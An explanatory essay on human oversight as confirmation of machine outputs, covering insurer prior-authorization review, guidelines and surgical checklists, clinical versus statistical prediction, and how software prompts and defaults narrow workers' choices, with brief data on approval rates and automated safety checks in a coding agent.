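# Human oversight as confirmation of machine outputs: agency, deskilling and rule-following

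## Judgement, execution and confirmation

In a confirmation workflow, a machine produces a decision or a draft and a person only approves, changes or rejects it. Offices, hospitals, government agencies and software teams now run some of their work this way. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist, a credit officer with a risk score and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. Each still signs the final decision, but Bader objects that the software has by then ranked the options, filtered the evidence and set the default, so much of the choice has already been made.

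Organisations have reasons to keep a person in the process. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of ways to combine human and machine decisions, points out that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can answer for a decision legally and ethically. The public also expects somebody to catch the machine's mistakes. The dispute is over how much that person still decides, and how years of approving the machine's outputs affect their ability to decide.

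### Terms

Judgement means deciding what to do in a particular case when no rule settles it. A rule is an instruction, fixed in advance, for what to do whenever certain conditions hold, such as "if the patient is under 18, send the request to the children's team". Execution means carrying out a step that someone or something else has already decided. Most jobs involve both. A nurse is executing when giving a drug at the prescribed hour, and uses judgement when noticing that the patient looks wrong and deciding to wake the doctor.

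Discretion is the room a worker has for using judgement. Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1978), compared it to "the hole in a doughnut", an open area that exists only because restrictions surround it. Molander, Grimen and Eriksen (2012), in *Professional Discretion and Accountability in the Welfare State*, point out that the word refers both to an area of judgement and decision and to a mode of reasoning. Here "discretion" means only the area, and "judgement" means the reasoning within it. Having discretion does not guarantee that a worker uses judgement, since an official with wide discretion may settle every case by habit. Judgement may also be needed where there is almost no discretion, as when a clerk has to decide whether "some breathlessness" in a doctor's note counts as the "shortness of breath at rest" on a form.

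An override is a reviewer's decision to change or reject a machine's output, and the agreement rate is the share of outputs that reviewers accept unchanged. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on a user's behalf. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action but reject 39% of the agent's plans.

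A high agreement rate can result from careful review of a good machine or careless review of any machine, and the rate alone does not show which. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 30 of them are wrong. A reviewer who changes exactly those 30 has an agreement rate of 97%, and so does one who changes 30 sound recommendations and accepts all the wrong ones. Anthropic takes its own 97% rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, but grants that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

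### A reviewer at a health insurer

American health insurers conduct utilization review, which *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) defines as the process for deciding whether to approve payment for services that a patient's physician has recommended. When the decision comes before the treatment, it is called prior authorization. Utilization review suits a comparison because it exists in three forms.

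In an invented case, a patient has asthma, and the family doctor asks the insurer to pay for visits to a lung specialist. The file shows that the patient stopped using a preventive inhaler after two weeks. Further down, the doctor's notes record that the patient stopped because the inhaler caused palpitations.

In open-file review, the reviewer reads the file and decides. Most review was once done this way. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) told doctors in 2001 that early reviewers had relied on their own clinical experience, and that written policies and training had since done much to standardise the job. An open-file reviewer who reads about the palpitations can conclude that the length of the inhaler trial is irrelevant, and that a patient who cannot tolerate the usual treatment needs a specialist. The insurer has fixed only the overall question of whether to pay under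 the terms of the policy.

In guideline review, the reviewer applies written criteria. Optum's *InterQual Specialty Referral Criteria* (2025), a commercial product for deciding on requests like this one, lays out the steps. The reviewer, typically not a physician, looks up the condition, picks the reason for the request (such as asthma with a complication) and selects the clinical statements that fit the patient. Rules beside the statements specify whether ONE, BOTH or ALL must hold. If the selections satisfy the rules, the result is "Criteria Met" and the reviewer approves the request.

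If the guideline requires three months on a preventive inhaler and the asthma patient hasn't met that requirement, the reviewer asks the doctor for more information. If that information does not satisfy the criteria, the case goes to a secondary reviewer who, much like an open-file reviewer, relies on the medical record, talks with the clinical team and personal clinical judgement. Under Optum's process, then, meeting a rule can be enough for approval, while a case that fails the rule goes to someone with discretion. The company describes its criteria as screening guidelines and warns that they cannot alone resolve the ambiguities of a particular case.

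In confirmation review, software goes through the file first. The reviewer then sees a short summary, a recommended decision ("Refuse: preventive treatment incomplete") and two buttons, Approve and Change. Pressing Approve accepts the recommendation, which in this case refuses the treatment. If the summary leaves out the palpitations, the reviewer sees no reason on the screen to disagree. To use the Change button well, the reviewer has to open the file and do the same work as an open-file reviewer.

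The screen is invented, but its elements exist in practice. Mello and colleagues report that insurers' AI tools often determine whether a patient meets the requirements and generate recommendations and letters. They worry that a machine-made summary gives medical reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer, and they want insurers to attest that a professional assesses complex requests without such a summary. In a 2024 survey of large insurers by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, 37% said they used AI for prior authorization. This figure does not measure how many of them give reviewers a ready-made decision.

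| | Who chose the question | Who chose the relevant facts | Who chose the options | Who chose the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-file review | The insurer in outline, the reviewer in detail | The reviewer | The reviewer, within the policy's terms | The reviewer |
| Guideline review | The guideline's writers | The guideline's writers; the reviewer looks for those facts in the file | The guideline's writers | The guideline's writers, through a rule that the reviewer applies |
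| Confirmation review | The insurer and the software's designers | The software | The screen's designers | The software, unless the reviewer changes it |

On paper, the confirming reviewer has more discretion than the guideline reviewer, because the Change button overrides any recommendation, while a guideline reviewer whose case fails the criteria can only ask for more information or pass the case on. But a reviewer can have full formal authority (the right to decide) and very little real authority (effective control over the outcome).

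### Four arrangements of person and machine

Engineers have graded the division of labour between people and machines for decades. Sheridan and Verplank devised the oldest well-known scale, which has ten levels, for the remote control of undersea vehicles, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) refined it by splitting tasks into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. For human oversight, four broader arrangements are enough, which differ in who acts first and in what happens if the person does nothing.

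The person may decide first and get the machine's feedback afterwards. For example, a hospital doctor enters a prescription, and the ordering software warns that the drug clashes with another on the patient's list. The doctor's decision stands if they ignore the warning. *Beyond AI advice* tests a stricter version, in which a person and an AI system judge the case independently and a human then approves the final choice. This version did better than giving people AI advice with explanations, except when the people were no more accurate than chance.

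The machine can also advise before the person decides, a workflow that *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) calls assisted prediction and describes as by far the most popular. Its example is a radiologist who uses computer vision to help read a scan. If the radiologist does nothing, there is no diagnosis, because someone still has to write one.

Under an approval requirement, the machine's output waits until a person accepts it. Claude Code long worked this way by default, asking before it ran a command or modified a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. WISeR is a partial example from public administration. It is a trial of AI-assisted prior authorization that Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, began in six states in January 2026. CMS, the agency in charge, aims for "auto-approvals" wherever possible, but its *WISeR Model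 Frequently Asked Questions* states that a human clinician must review every refusal. Elsewhere, the same document states that the clinician, "not a machine", makes any recommendation to refuse. Which description is accurate depends on whether the clinician first sees the patient's record or a proposed refusal. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reported that some doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous" and full of red tape.

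Finally, the machine may act unless the person objects. Claude Code moved in this direction in August 2026, when Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Routine actions now go ahead without a request for approval. The user can interrupt or switch back to manual approval, but a separate classifier does the regular checking and blocks actions it rates as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent returns to asking the user.

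Real systems often combine these arrangements by sorting cases, so that human reviewers no longer see the easy ones. Online platforms commonly let a model remove obviously prohibited posts and send the ambiguous ones to human moderators. Insurers are starting to handle approvals similarly. Humana and the records company athenahealth resolve over 70% of electronic prior authorization requests "touch-free", according to Pennic (2026), in *Humana and athenahealth Expand Nationwide FHIR-Based Electronic Prior Authorization Across 180,000 Clinicians*. Humana also has a new pilot with the Louisiana hospital system Ochsner that uses AI to automate most of the request process, as Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported on 4 December in *Humana, Ochsner partner on AI prior authorization pilot*. Some systems also move from one arrangement to another over time. Utah has approved medical pilots that could end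 with AI providing care plans and medications without human review, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, and that they can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every step.

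### The claims in dispute

Critics of confirmation workflows make two claims that need different evidence. The first is that approving uses less judgement than deciding. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent about to write a report. It can ask the user what the report should achieve, or it can pick a format itself, such as bullet points, and ask the user to confirm. The user has to think about readers and purposes to answer the open question, but can confirm the format just by finding nothing wrong with it.

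Some evidence suggests that the work itself changes. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared the steps that people took with and without AI. When workers used AI for parts of a task, their steps had 76.8% alignment with those of unaided workers. When they handed over entire tasks, alignment fell to 40.3%, and their activity shifted from building to reviewing and debugging. But debugging someone else's draft can take plenty of judgement, and so can rejecting a plan, which Claude Code's users do 39% of the time. The claim is more plausible for choosing between two buttons on a screen than for reviewing in general.

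The other claim is that approving weakens the ability to judge. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and writes none. Lawyers learn to notice a missing clause by drafting, so the machine has taken over the practice that reviewing depends on. For an experienced lawyer this would be deskilling, the loss of a skill already held, while a trainee might never acquire the skill. The essay relies more on this mechanism than on measurements of lawyers. The claim also does not follow from the one about judgement in approving, since a reviewer might use very little judgement at work but maintain the ability to judge by handling some cases unaided.

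An older view, opposed to both, is that less discretion often means better and fairer decisions. Two open-file reviewers may read the asthma patient's file and disagree, and the patient has no say in which of them gets it. A rule at least treats the same facts the same way. *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026) reports that refusal rates ranged from 2% to 25% among insurers in 2025. This is weak support for the view because the figures compare companies rather than reviewers, and companies may differ in their rules and in the requests they receive.

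The evidence on accuracy is more direct. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalysed a study in which clinicians assessed possible melanomas with and without AI support. With support, they scored about 0.084 higher than on their own but about 0.021 lower than the AI alone. That shortfall is just under two standard errors, so chance might explain it. When the AI gave explanations, the shortfall grew to 0.033, about three standard errors. If that result holds up, the clinicians' discretion to depart from the AI made the decisions slightly worse.

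Anthropic's test of its own product found a much larger gap in the same direction. In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one permission prompt was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had none of their own work at risk and might have been more careful if they had. Still, the gap is too wide to assume that relying on a person to approve commands is safer.

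*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* also cites a counterexample, a coding benchmark on which the agent alone passed 0.67% of tasks, people alone 18.89%, and the two together 31.11%. The agent was so weak that removing the human's discretion would have eliminated nearly all of the successes.

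## How guidelines and checklists turn judgement into steps

Insurers had guidelines long before they had software that recommends decisions, and guidelines already shift much of the decision from the reviewer to the people who write the criteria. This shift may have limits, since philosophers have argued for more than two centuries that no set of rules can determine how it applies in every case.

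### What rules leave to the person who applies them

Immanuel Kant gave the basic argument in *The Analytic of Principles*, part of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). To apply a rule, a person has to recognise whether the case at hand falls under it. Suppose an insurer's guideline allows a specialist visit for "severe asthma" and a reviewer cannot tell whether a patient's asthma is severe. The insurer can add a rule that asthma is severe if it wakes the patient at least once a week, but someone then has to decide whether a night of coughing counts. A rule about coughing would also have borderline cases, so at some point a person has to recognise that a rule fits without using another rule. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that "can be practised only, and cannot be taught".

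Kant added that a physician or a judge may know excellent rules well enough to teach them and still stumble in applying them, because they lack natural ability or practice on real cases. Examples help, and he called them the "go-cart of judgment", after the frame in which toddlers learned to walk. But he also warned that people who rely on examples get used to treating rules as formulas.

The argument shows that applying any guideline takes some judgement, but not how much. Checking whether a patient is under 18 takes hardly any. Kant is also writing only about judging whether a case falls under a given rule. A reviewer who reads about the asthma patient's palpitations and disregards the inhaler requirement makes a different kind of judgement. The reviewer knows that the patient fails the rule, but judges that the rule should not decide the case.

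Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what fixes the meaning of a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) presents the problem through Saul Kripke's 1982 reading. Someone who has never dealt with numbers above 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant a different operation, "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The right answer would then be 5. Every sum the person has done fits both operations. Citing a general instruction for adding does not help, because the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the instruction too, and the words of any explanation of it.

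Kripke called the sceptic's suggestion "absolutely wild", and nobody adds like that. The puzzle is why nobody does, if the words of the rule don't exclude it. John McDowell and Alexander Miller draw one answer from Wittgenstein, which is that people do not normally interpret a rule before following it. Training in a shared practice enables them to apply it directly. If so, two reviewers who tick the same box for "some breathlessness" may agree largely because they trained in the same way, and new staff with different training might apply the same text differently. The puzzle arises just as much for addition, where people agree almost perfectly, so it is not evidence that medicine is too subtle for rules.

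In *Rules* (2022), the historian Lorraine Daston distinguishes thick rules from thin ones. Thick rules come with examples, exceptions and advice for a reader who will have to adapt them, while thin rules are short and meant to be carried out the same way every time. The Rule of Saint Benedict, a sixth-century code for monasteries, is thick because it sets out meals in detail but lets the abbot allow more food when the work has been heavy. A thick rule for the asthma case might be "See that the patient has given ordinary treatment a fair try, bearing in mind that some cannot tolerate it." The thin version is "three months on a preventive inhaler".

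Daston argues that thin rules work well where conditions are stable and uniform, often because somebody has worked to make them so. Her distinction shows that a written rule can still leave room for judgement, but it does not show that thick rules are better. One reviewer may take "a fair try" to mean two weeks and another six months, and the patient has no way to find out which meaning applies.

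In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argue that experts have largely stopped using rules. They describe five stages of skill, from novice to expert. A learner driver changes gear at the speeds the instructor has named, a more advanced one also listens to the engine, and an expert changes gear without noticing any decision. The brothers also describe US Air Force instructors who taught trainee pilots a fixed order for scanning the instruments. Psychologists recorded the instructors' eye movements and found that the instructors did not follow this order themselves.

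If the Dreyfus account is right, experts who are asked for their rules may give the ones they learned as beginners. The stages in the account describe how people reach decisions much more than whether those decisions are right. A reviewer who never learns what happened to the patients can decide fluently and wrongly for years.

### How a practice becomes a set of criteria

Jens Lundegård, a Swedish family doctor and researcher, writes on The Ethics Blog that guidelines began as simple support for individual decisions. He says many now set out whole care processes that span several professions and long periods, with measurable indicators. Mannion and Exworthy (2017), in *(Re) Making the Procrustean Bed?*, report the claim that medicine is industrialising in three phases (formalisation, standardisation and automation) and that health systems had reached the second.

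The invented insurer that employs the asthma reviewer can go through the same process. It begins by asking its experienced reviewers how they decide on requests to see a lung specialist. They say they check whether ordinary treatment has had a fair try and look for signs that the family doctor is stuck. They leave out some of what they do. For example, one reviewer may unknowingly give extra weight to letters from doctors who rarely refer anyone.

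The guideline's writers then need criteria that different people can check in the same way. "A fair try" becomes three months of prescriptions for a preventive inhaler, because prescriptions appear in pharmacy records. No record shows that a doctor is stuck, so that consideration is left out. *General practitioners and management control through guidelines* (Lundegård, Grauman and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this kind from interviews with 11 experienced Swedish general practitioners (GPs). One GP's referrals were returned because they lacked the patient's body mass index, even when the letter described severe sciatica with loss of muscle function. Someone with no medical knowledge could check for a missing number, and the GP wondered whether the people returning the referrals had any.

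Next, the writers turn the criteria into if-then steps. If the patient has asthma, has used a preventive inhaler for three months and has had two serious attacks within a year, the reviewer approves the visit. A careful writer will add an exception for patients who cannot tolerate the inhaler. The palpitations then count, but only if the reviewer finds them in the notes and recognises them as intolerance. Writers can only include the exceptions they think of, and each one makes the guideline longer.

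Once the reviewer has to tick a box for every criterion, the insurer can count the ticks. Having to keep records takes time and affects what people write down. The Swedish GPs told Lundegård and colleagues that they documented extra carefully in case of an audit, although most did not seem very worried about one.

Counting steps also makes it possible to attach money or blame to them. In 2004 Britain's National Health Service began tying part of family doctors' income to a list of indicators. Campbell, Reeves and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Pay for Performance on the Quality of Primary Care in England*, found that care for asthma and diabetes at first improved faster than before. By 2007 the improvement had slowed, and the parts of asthma and heart care that earned no payment had got worse. The asthma reviewer's insurer might use the counts to assign blame instead, by having managers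 compare reviewers on how many of their approvals lack the required ticks.

By this stage, departing from the guideline takes more work than following it. A reviewer who turns down the asthma patient under the three-month rule doesn't have to explain the decision. Nobody has told the reviewer to ignore the patient's palpitations, but approving the visit because of them means writing a justification and perhaps defending it at the next audit, or, under a process like Optum's, passing the case to a colleague with more discretion.

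A guideline can also relieve the person following it of responsibility. One of the Swedish GPs found it useful to cite the guideline when refusing opioids to patients with chronic pain not caused by cancer. That seems reasonable, since citing it spares the doctor an argument with each patient. Other GPs admitted ordering the recommended tests as an easy way out, even though the tests did nothing about the patient's underlying problem.

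Even so, the same GPs said that they often departed from guidelines. One skipped some of the yearly check-ups for patients with asthma and diabetes because there was no time, and accepted poor figures in the quality registry as a result. Mannion and Exworthy cite reviews in which clinicians followed guidelines only about half the time. The GPs in the Swedish study were all qualified specialists, though, and they thought that junior doctors found it harder to depart from guidelines.

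### Pathways and checklists in hospitals

Stefan Timmermans and Marc Berg explained in *Standardization in Action* (1997) why a medical standard never simply replaces the practice it describes. They studied protocols for resuscitation and cancer treatment, and found that staff constantly adjusted them to the patient, the equipment and one another. They called the result "local universality". As Mannion and Exworthy summarise it, a protocol has to become part of existing work while also changing that work, and no central actor coordinates the process.

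In *Pathways to professionalism?*, Martin, Kocman and colleagues (2017) describe this happening in six British hospitals taking part in EPOCH, a national trial to improve emergency abdominal surgery. The trial's 37-point care pathway specified who should do what and when. The researchers conducted 53 interviews and observed for 216 hours.

A lot of earlier research had found that doctors resisted such pathways, but almost everyone in this study welcomed the idea. Surgeons who specialise in something else often perform these operations at night, on very sick patients. One surgeon described the moment when the anaesthetist points out that nobody has matched blood for the patient.

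Problems began with the items that did not suit every patient. Several hospitals introduced a "boarding pass", a form that staff had to complete before the operation. One version required a blood sample from an artery, which is painful to take, and surgical teams were reluctant to take one from a young person who did not seem very ill.

The pathway also called for every patient with at least a 5% risk of death to go to critical care afterwards. Beds were scarce, and admitting one patient could mean moving another out. All but one of the hospitals gave up on the requirement but kept the risk calculation behind it, which doctors could do in moments on a phone. The calculation became one of the most consistently used parts of the pathway. It had worked badly as an automatic trigger for admission, but it gave doctors useful information. Previously, a surgeon might ring intensive care at three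 in the morning and say only that the patient probably needed a bed. With a score, the two doctors could discuss how great the danger was.

Staff in these hospitals clearly used the pathway with judgement, but it is unclear whether their patients benefited. The doctors who led the work were mostly enthusiasts for it, and the trial as a whole did not save lives. Peden, Stephens and colleagues (2019) reported in *Effectiveness of a national quality improvement programme to improve survival after emergency abdominal surgery* that 16% of patients died within 90 days both with and without the programme.

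*Neither magic bullet nor a mere tool* (Kocman, Stöckelová and colleagues, 2019) re-examines data from two of these six hospitals, so it is not independent evidence, but it looks more closely at the boarding pass, which it calls a boarding card. Staff used this single sheet of paper to remind themselves what to do, to pause and check before booking an operating theatre, and to supply the improvement team with figures. The team also hoped the card would carry clinical information from one doctor to the next, but other forms already did that.

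Using the same items as reminders and audit questions led to conflict over wording. For keeping the patient warm, a couple of key words were enough as a reminder, since any anaesthetist would know what to do. The audit question was "Has active patient warming been undertaken?" One anaesthetist pointed out that nobody should warm a patient whose temperature is 39°C, so the correct treatment earned a "no" and a worse score. Doctors wanted to ask instead whether staff had considered warming. This wording lets them use judgement without losing marks, but it weakens the audit because a tick for "considered" doesn't show whether the doctor gave it any thought.

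The audit was unreliable. A research nurse looked for the cards from 17 operations and found only seven filled in, five of them completely. The team treated the missing records as a failure of care as well as paperwork, on the principle that anything not recorded did not happen. But an anaesthetist at the same hospital described treating a patient who was close to death and filling in the card afterwards.

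For *Connective Routines*, Kuiper (2018) spent about 140 hours observing surgery at a Dutch teaching hospital that used a version of the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. The checklist consisted of a team briefing in the morning, a "time-out" just before the first incision and a "sign-out" before the patient left the theatre. General surgery teams reliably checked the patient's identity, the operation and any allergies, but treated the remaining items more loosely. In one time-out, a trainee surgeon stopped after the allergies, and an assistant mumbled the hygiene item and wrote the team's names on the whiteboard by herself. This completed the list, but the team was meant to go through those items together. The assistant told Kuiper that the checklist went smoothly when the doctors were approachable.

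A chest surgery team performed the time-out from memory. It left out some of the standard items and added one about prosthetic devices, which mattered for its patients. Kuiper regards such departures as a practical way of coping, and sometimes as the best solution available. The added item looks like good judgement, but the omissions are harder to defend. When Kuiper asked a trainee on the team about the morning briefing, the trainee first confused it with the time-out and then said the team had no briefing. The trainee could not have judged the briefing unnecessary, because he did not know it was on the checklist.

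Kuiper also notes that studies based on hospitals' own records report compliance of up to 99% or 100%. But researchers who watch operations find that staff complete the whole checklist about 30% of the time and part of it about 55% of the time.

### Whether surgical checklists save lives

Two large studies of the surgical checklist had different results. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, introduced a 19-item list in eight hospitals in eight countries. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with the three months after.

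| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 operations |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

The declines in the eight hospitals were too large to attribute to chance, but those in Ontario were small enough that they could be due to chance. The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a 20% drop in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so they are consistent with a modest benefit but not with the halving seen in 2009.

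Ontario's hospitals had less to gain, since their patients were already about half as likely to die as those in the 2009 study. Most of the improvement in survival in that study came from the four hospitals in poorer countries. Deaths in the four richer ones fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals, or the presence of researchers, may have contributed to the fall in deaths.

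The other likely reason is that the hospitals used the list differently. The eight hospitals had volunteered and had local teams to train staff and collect data, but the share of patients who received all six tracked safety measures still rose only from 34% to 57%. Ontario's hospitals adopted the list after pressure from the province, which made them report their compliance publicly, and they reported nearly perfect compliance. If actual use was closer to what observers have found elsewhere, the Ontario study measured the effect of requiring a checklist more than the effect of using one.

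Critics made a similar point about a celebrated checklist programme in Michigan that sharply reduced bloodstream infections from catheters in intensive care. According to Kocman and colleagues, the critics argued that much of the success came from networks of staff who persuaded one another to take the problem seriously, rather than from the checklist alone.

### The case for rules

A checklist mainly guards against forgetting. Psychologists have gone further and argued that rules often outperform expert judgement on the same task.

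Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of combining facts about a person into a forecast. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts in their head. In statistical prediction, a formula or table based on past cases combines them. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies, on questions such as who would succeed in training or break parole, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the expert. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) gathered 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The formula was clearly better in 63 and the experts in 8, and the rest were roughly ties. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate, and letting the experts interview the person did not narrow this gap.

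Experts lose partly because they are inconsistent. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company whose underwriters priced the same cases independently. The executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

Lewis Goldberg showed how much inconsistency alone can cost. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), he took the diagnoses that 29 psychologists had made from patients' test scores and fitted a formula to each psychologist's habits. Most of these formulas then diagnosed patients more accurately than the psychologists they imitated. An equation that researchers on judgement have used since the 1960s, the lens model equation, explains how this is possible:

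accuracy = G × E × S + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − S²)

Accuracy here is the correlation between an expert's judgements and the true outcomes. E measures how well the best weighted sum of the recorded facts predicts the outcomes. S measures how well a weighted sum predicts the expert's judgements, and so how consistently the expert weighs the facts. G is the correlation between those two sums. C is the correlation between what each sum leaves unexplained, so it captures anything the expert gets right by other means, such as noticing an unrecorded fact.

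Suppose E is 0.6, G is 0.9, S is 0.7 and C is zero. The expert's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.38. A formula that imitates the expert is perfectly consistent, so S becomes 1 and accuracy rises to 0.54. The expert would need a C of about 0.28 to do as well as the formula, so defenders of expert judgement are in effect claiming that C is large.

An insurer's guideline may not be a formula of this kind. Mannion and Exworthy point out that official standards sometimes rest on opinion and consensus, and a committee may have chosen three months because it sounded reasonable. But Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979), found that even crude formulas that give every fact the same weight often outperform experts. A rule can therefore be far from ideal and still improve on unaided judgement if it includes the right facts. If it includes the wrong ones, it repeats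 the same mistake for every patient, though that mistake is easier to find and correct than the differing errors of fifty reviewers.

Some doctors argue for rules. One of the GPs interviewed by Lundegård and colleagues said that patients should not suffer because their doctor is having a bad day, and that doctors do not see their own shortcomings. Another credited asthma guidelines with saving lives.

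### Unusual cases

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to his view. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would stick with the formula, because it doesn't account for broken legs. The palpitations in the asthma case may play the same role as the broken leg.

Meehl doubted that many expert overrides were like this one. A broken leg is easy to verify and certain to affect an evening out, while experts tend to depart from formulas on much weaker grounds. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported that people who saw a formula's result and could override it usually did worse than if they had always followed it.

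The objection can still succeed if the exceptions matter enough. Suppose that a guideline gives the wrong answer for 20 of 500 patients. A reviewer with full discretion overrides it 60 times, correcting 15 of the 20 errors and making 45 new ones. If all errors are equally bad, the patients would be better off with the guideline alone. But if all 60 overrides approve specialist visits that the guideline would have refused, the reviewer's discretion is worth having when wrongly refusing a visit does more than three times as much harm as wrongly approving one.

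It also matters whether reviewers can learn to spot the exceptions. Kahneman and Klein, a critic and a defender of expert intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuition should be trusted only where the environment is regular enough to learn from and people get good feedback on their decisions. A family doctor sees many patients again and learns what became of them, but an insurance reviewer who refuses a visit may never hear of the patient again, which is a reason to trust the reviewer's hunches less.

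The GPs in the Swedish study also said they frequently saw patients with chronic pain, several illnesses at once or diffuse symptoms, for whom guidelines were of little use. They described harm from following recommendations too rigidly. In one case they described, an elderly woman with anaemia underwent a bone marrow biopsy although she had found an earlier one terrible and tried to object. The biopsy found no cancer, and she had back pain for months afterwards. Half of the research team were GPs themselves, and the study draws on the accounts of only 11 doctors, so it cannot show how often such things happen.

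In *When Execution Replaces Judgment*, the physician William Aird (2026) makes a broader complaint about the order in which hospital doctors now work. A trainee types a suspected diagnosis into the computer, opens the matching pathway and places the orders, sometimes before seeing the patient. Aird accepts that evidence-based medicine has saved lives and "raised the floor", but argues that guidelines depend on someone having already worked out what kind of problem the patient has and which dangers matter most. If that person got it wrong, following the guideline perfectly can still harm the patient.

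Aird bases the claim that many of the most serious errors begin this way on experience, and gives no figures for how often it happens. The studies that Meehl and Grove collected do not refute the claim, because they compare experts and formulas on a question that somebody has already chosen, such as whether a patient will relapse. Aird is concerned with choosing the question. The asthma guideline, for instance, covers only whether the patient should see a lung specialist. Palpitations can be a harmless side effect of an inhaler, but they can also come from a heart condition, which may require a different specialist.

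## How algorithmic prompts narrow a worker's choices

An algorithmic prompt is an alert, score, ranking, default or draft that software shows a worker at the moment of decision. It may contain the same rule as an insurer's written guideline, such as a requirement of three months on a preventive inhaler. But a reviewer has to open the guideline to use it, while software can determine which cases the rule comes up in and when the worker sees it. The software can also fill in an answer, make any other answer more work, and record who gave a different one.

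### What software adds to a written rule

Someone who works from a written guideline has to notice that it applies. A doctor with a guideline on kidney injury must first suspect that a patient has one. Software can check every blood test in the hospital and flag the patients who fit the criteria, including some whom nobody was worried about. Those patients clearly benefit. But the doctor's attention now goes first to the flagged patients, and a patient without a flag can seem to have been checked already.

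A written rule also leaves the worker free to choose when to consult it. The asthma reviewer could read the file and form an opinion before looking up the criteria. When a recommendation appears at the top of the screen, the reviewer knows the proposed answer before reading about the palpitations. This timing is useful for some decisions. For example, a warning that two drugs interact badly is most useful while the doctor is still typing the prescription.

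A default is the outcome that follows if the worker changes nothing. A blank form has no default because the reviewer has to write "approve" or "refuse", whereas a form that already reads "refuse" can be finished with one click. Defaults can have large effects even when departing from them is easy. Patel, Day and colleagues (2016), in *Generic Medication Prescription Rates After Health System–Wide Redesign of Default Options Within the Electronic Health Record*, studied an American health system that added a box to its prescribing screen, so that patients got the generic version of a drug unless the doctor ticked the box. Generic prescribing rose from 75.3% to 98.4%. Most doctors probably had no medical reason to prescribe a brand-name drug, so this default did little harm. An insurer could use the same method to make refusal the default for specialist visits.

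Departing from a prompt can also take much more effort than ticking a box. Under a paper guideline, a reviewer who makes an exception may have to justify it at an audit months later. Software can require the justification immediately and block the next case until the reviewer has typed it. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested an extreme version in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. They randomly assigned some doctors to an alert that almost completely blocked them from ordering an antibiotic together with the blood thinner warfarin. These doctors gave up the order 57% of the time, against 14% in the comparison group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had also impeded justified exceptions, delaying treatment that four patients needed.

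A manager has to pull files and read them to find out who departs from a paper guideline. Software records each departure with a name and a time, so the manager can rank reviewers by override rate in seconds. The log can help an insurer find a bad rule, since a rule that every reviewer overrides probably needs rewriting. But it is poor evidence of how carefully reviewers work, because a careless acceptance leaves the same record as a careful one.

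### The kidney injury alert

In 2015 acute hospitals in England had to introduce an electronic alert for acute kidney injury, which is sudden and potentially fatal damage to the kidneys. The software compares a patient's blood level of creatinine, a by-product of normal muscle activity, with earlier results. If the level has changed enough, the software issues a warning at one of three stages of severity. In *Dismembering organisation*, Bailey, Pierides and colleagues (2020) used 37 days of observation and 49 interviews to study how two hospitals built their procedures around the alert.

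They distinguish care work, which people do for patients, from algorithmic work, which people do mainly to keep an algorithm functioning. Tracking down an old blood result from another hospital so that the software has something to compare can be algorithmic work, though a doctor may want the result too. Somebody has to judge whether the search will help the patient or only complete the software's data, and the two hospitals differed in who could make that judgement.

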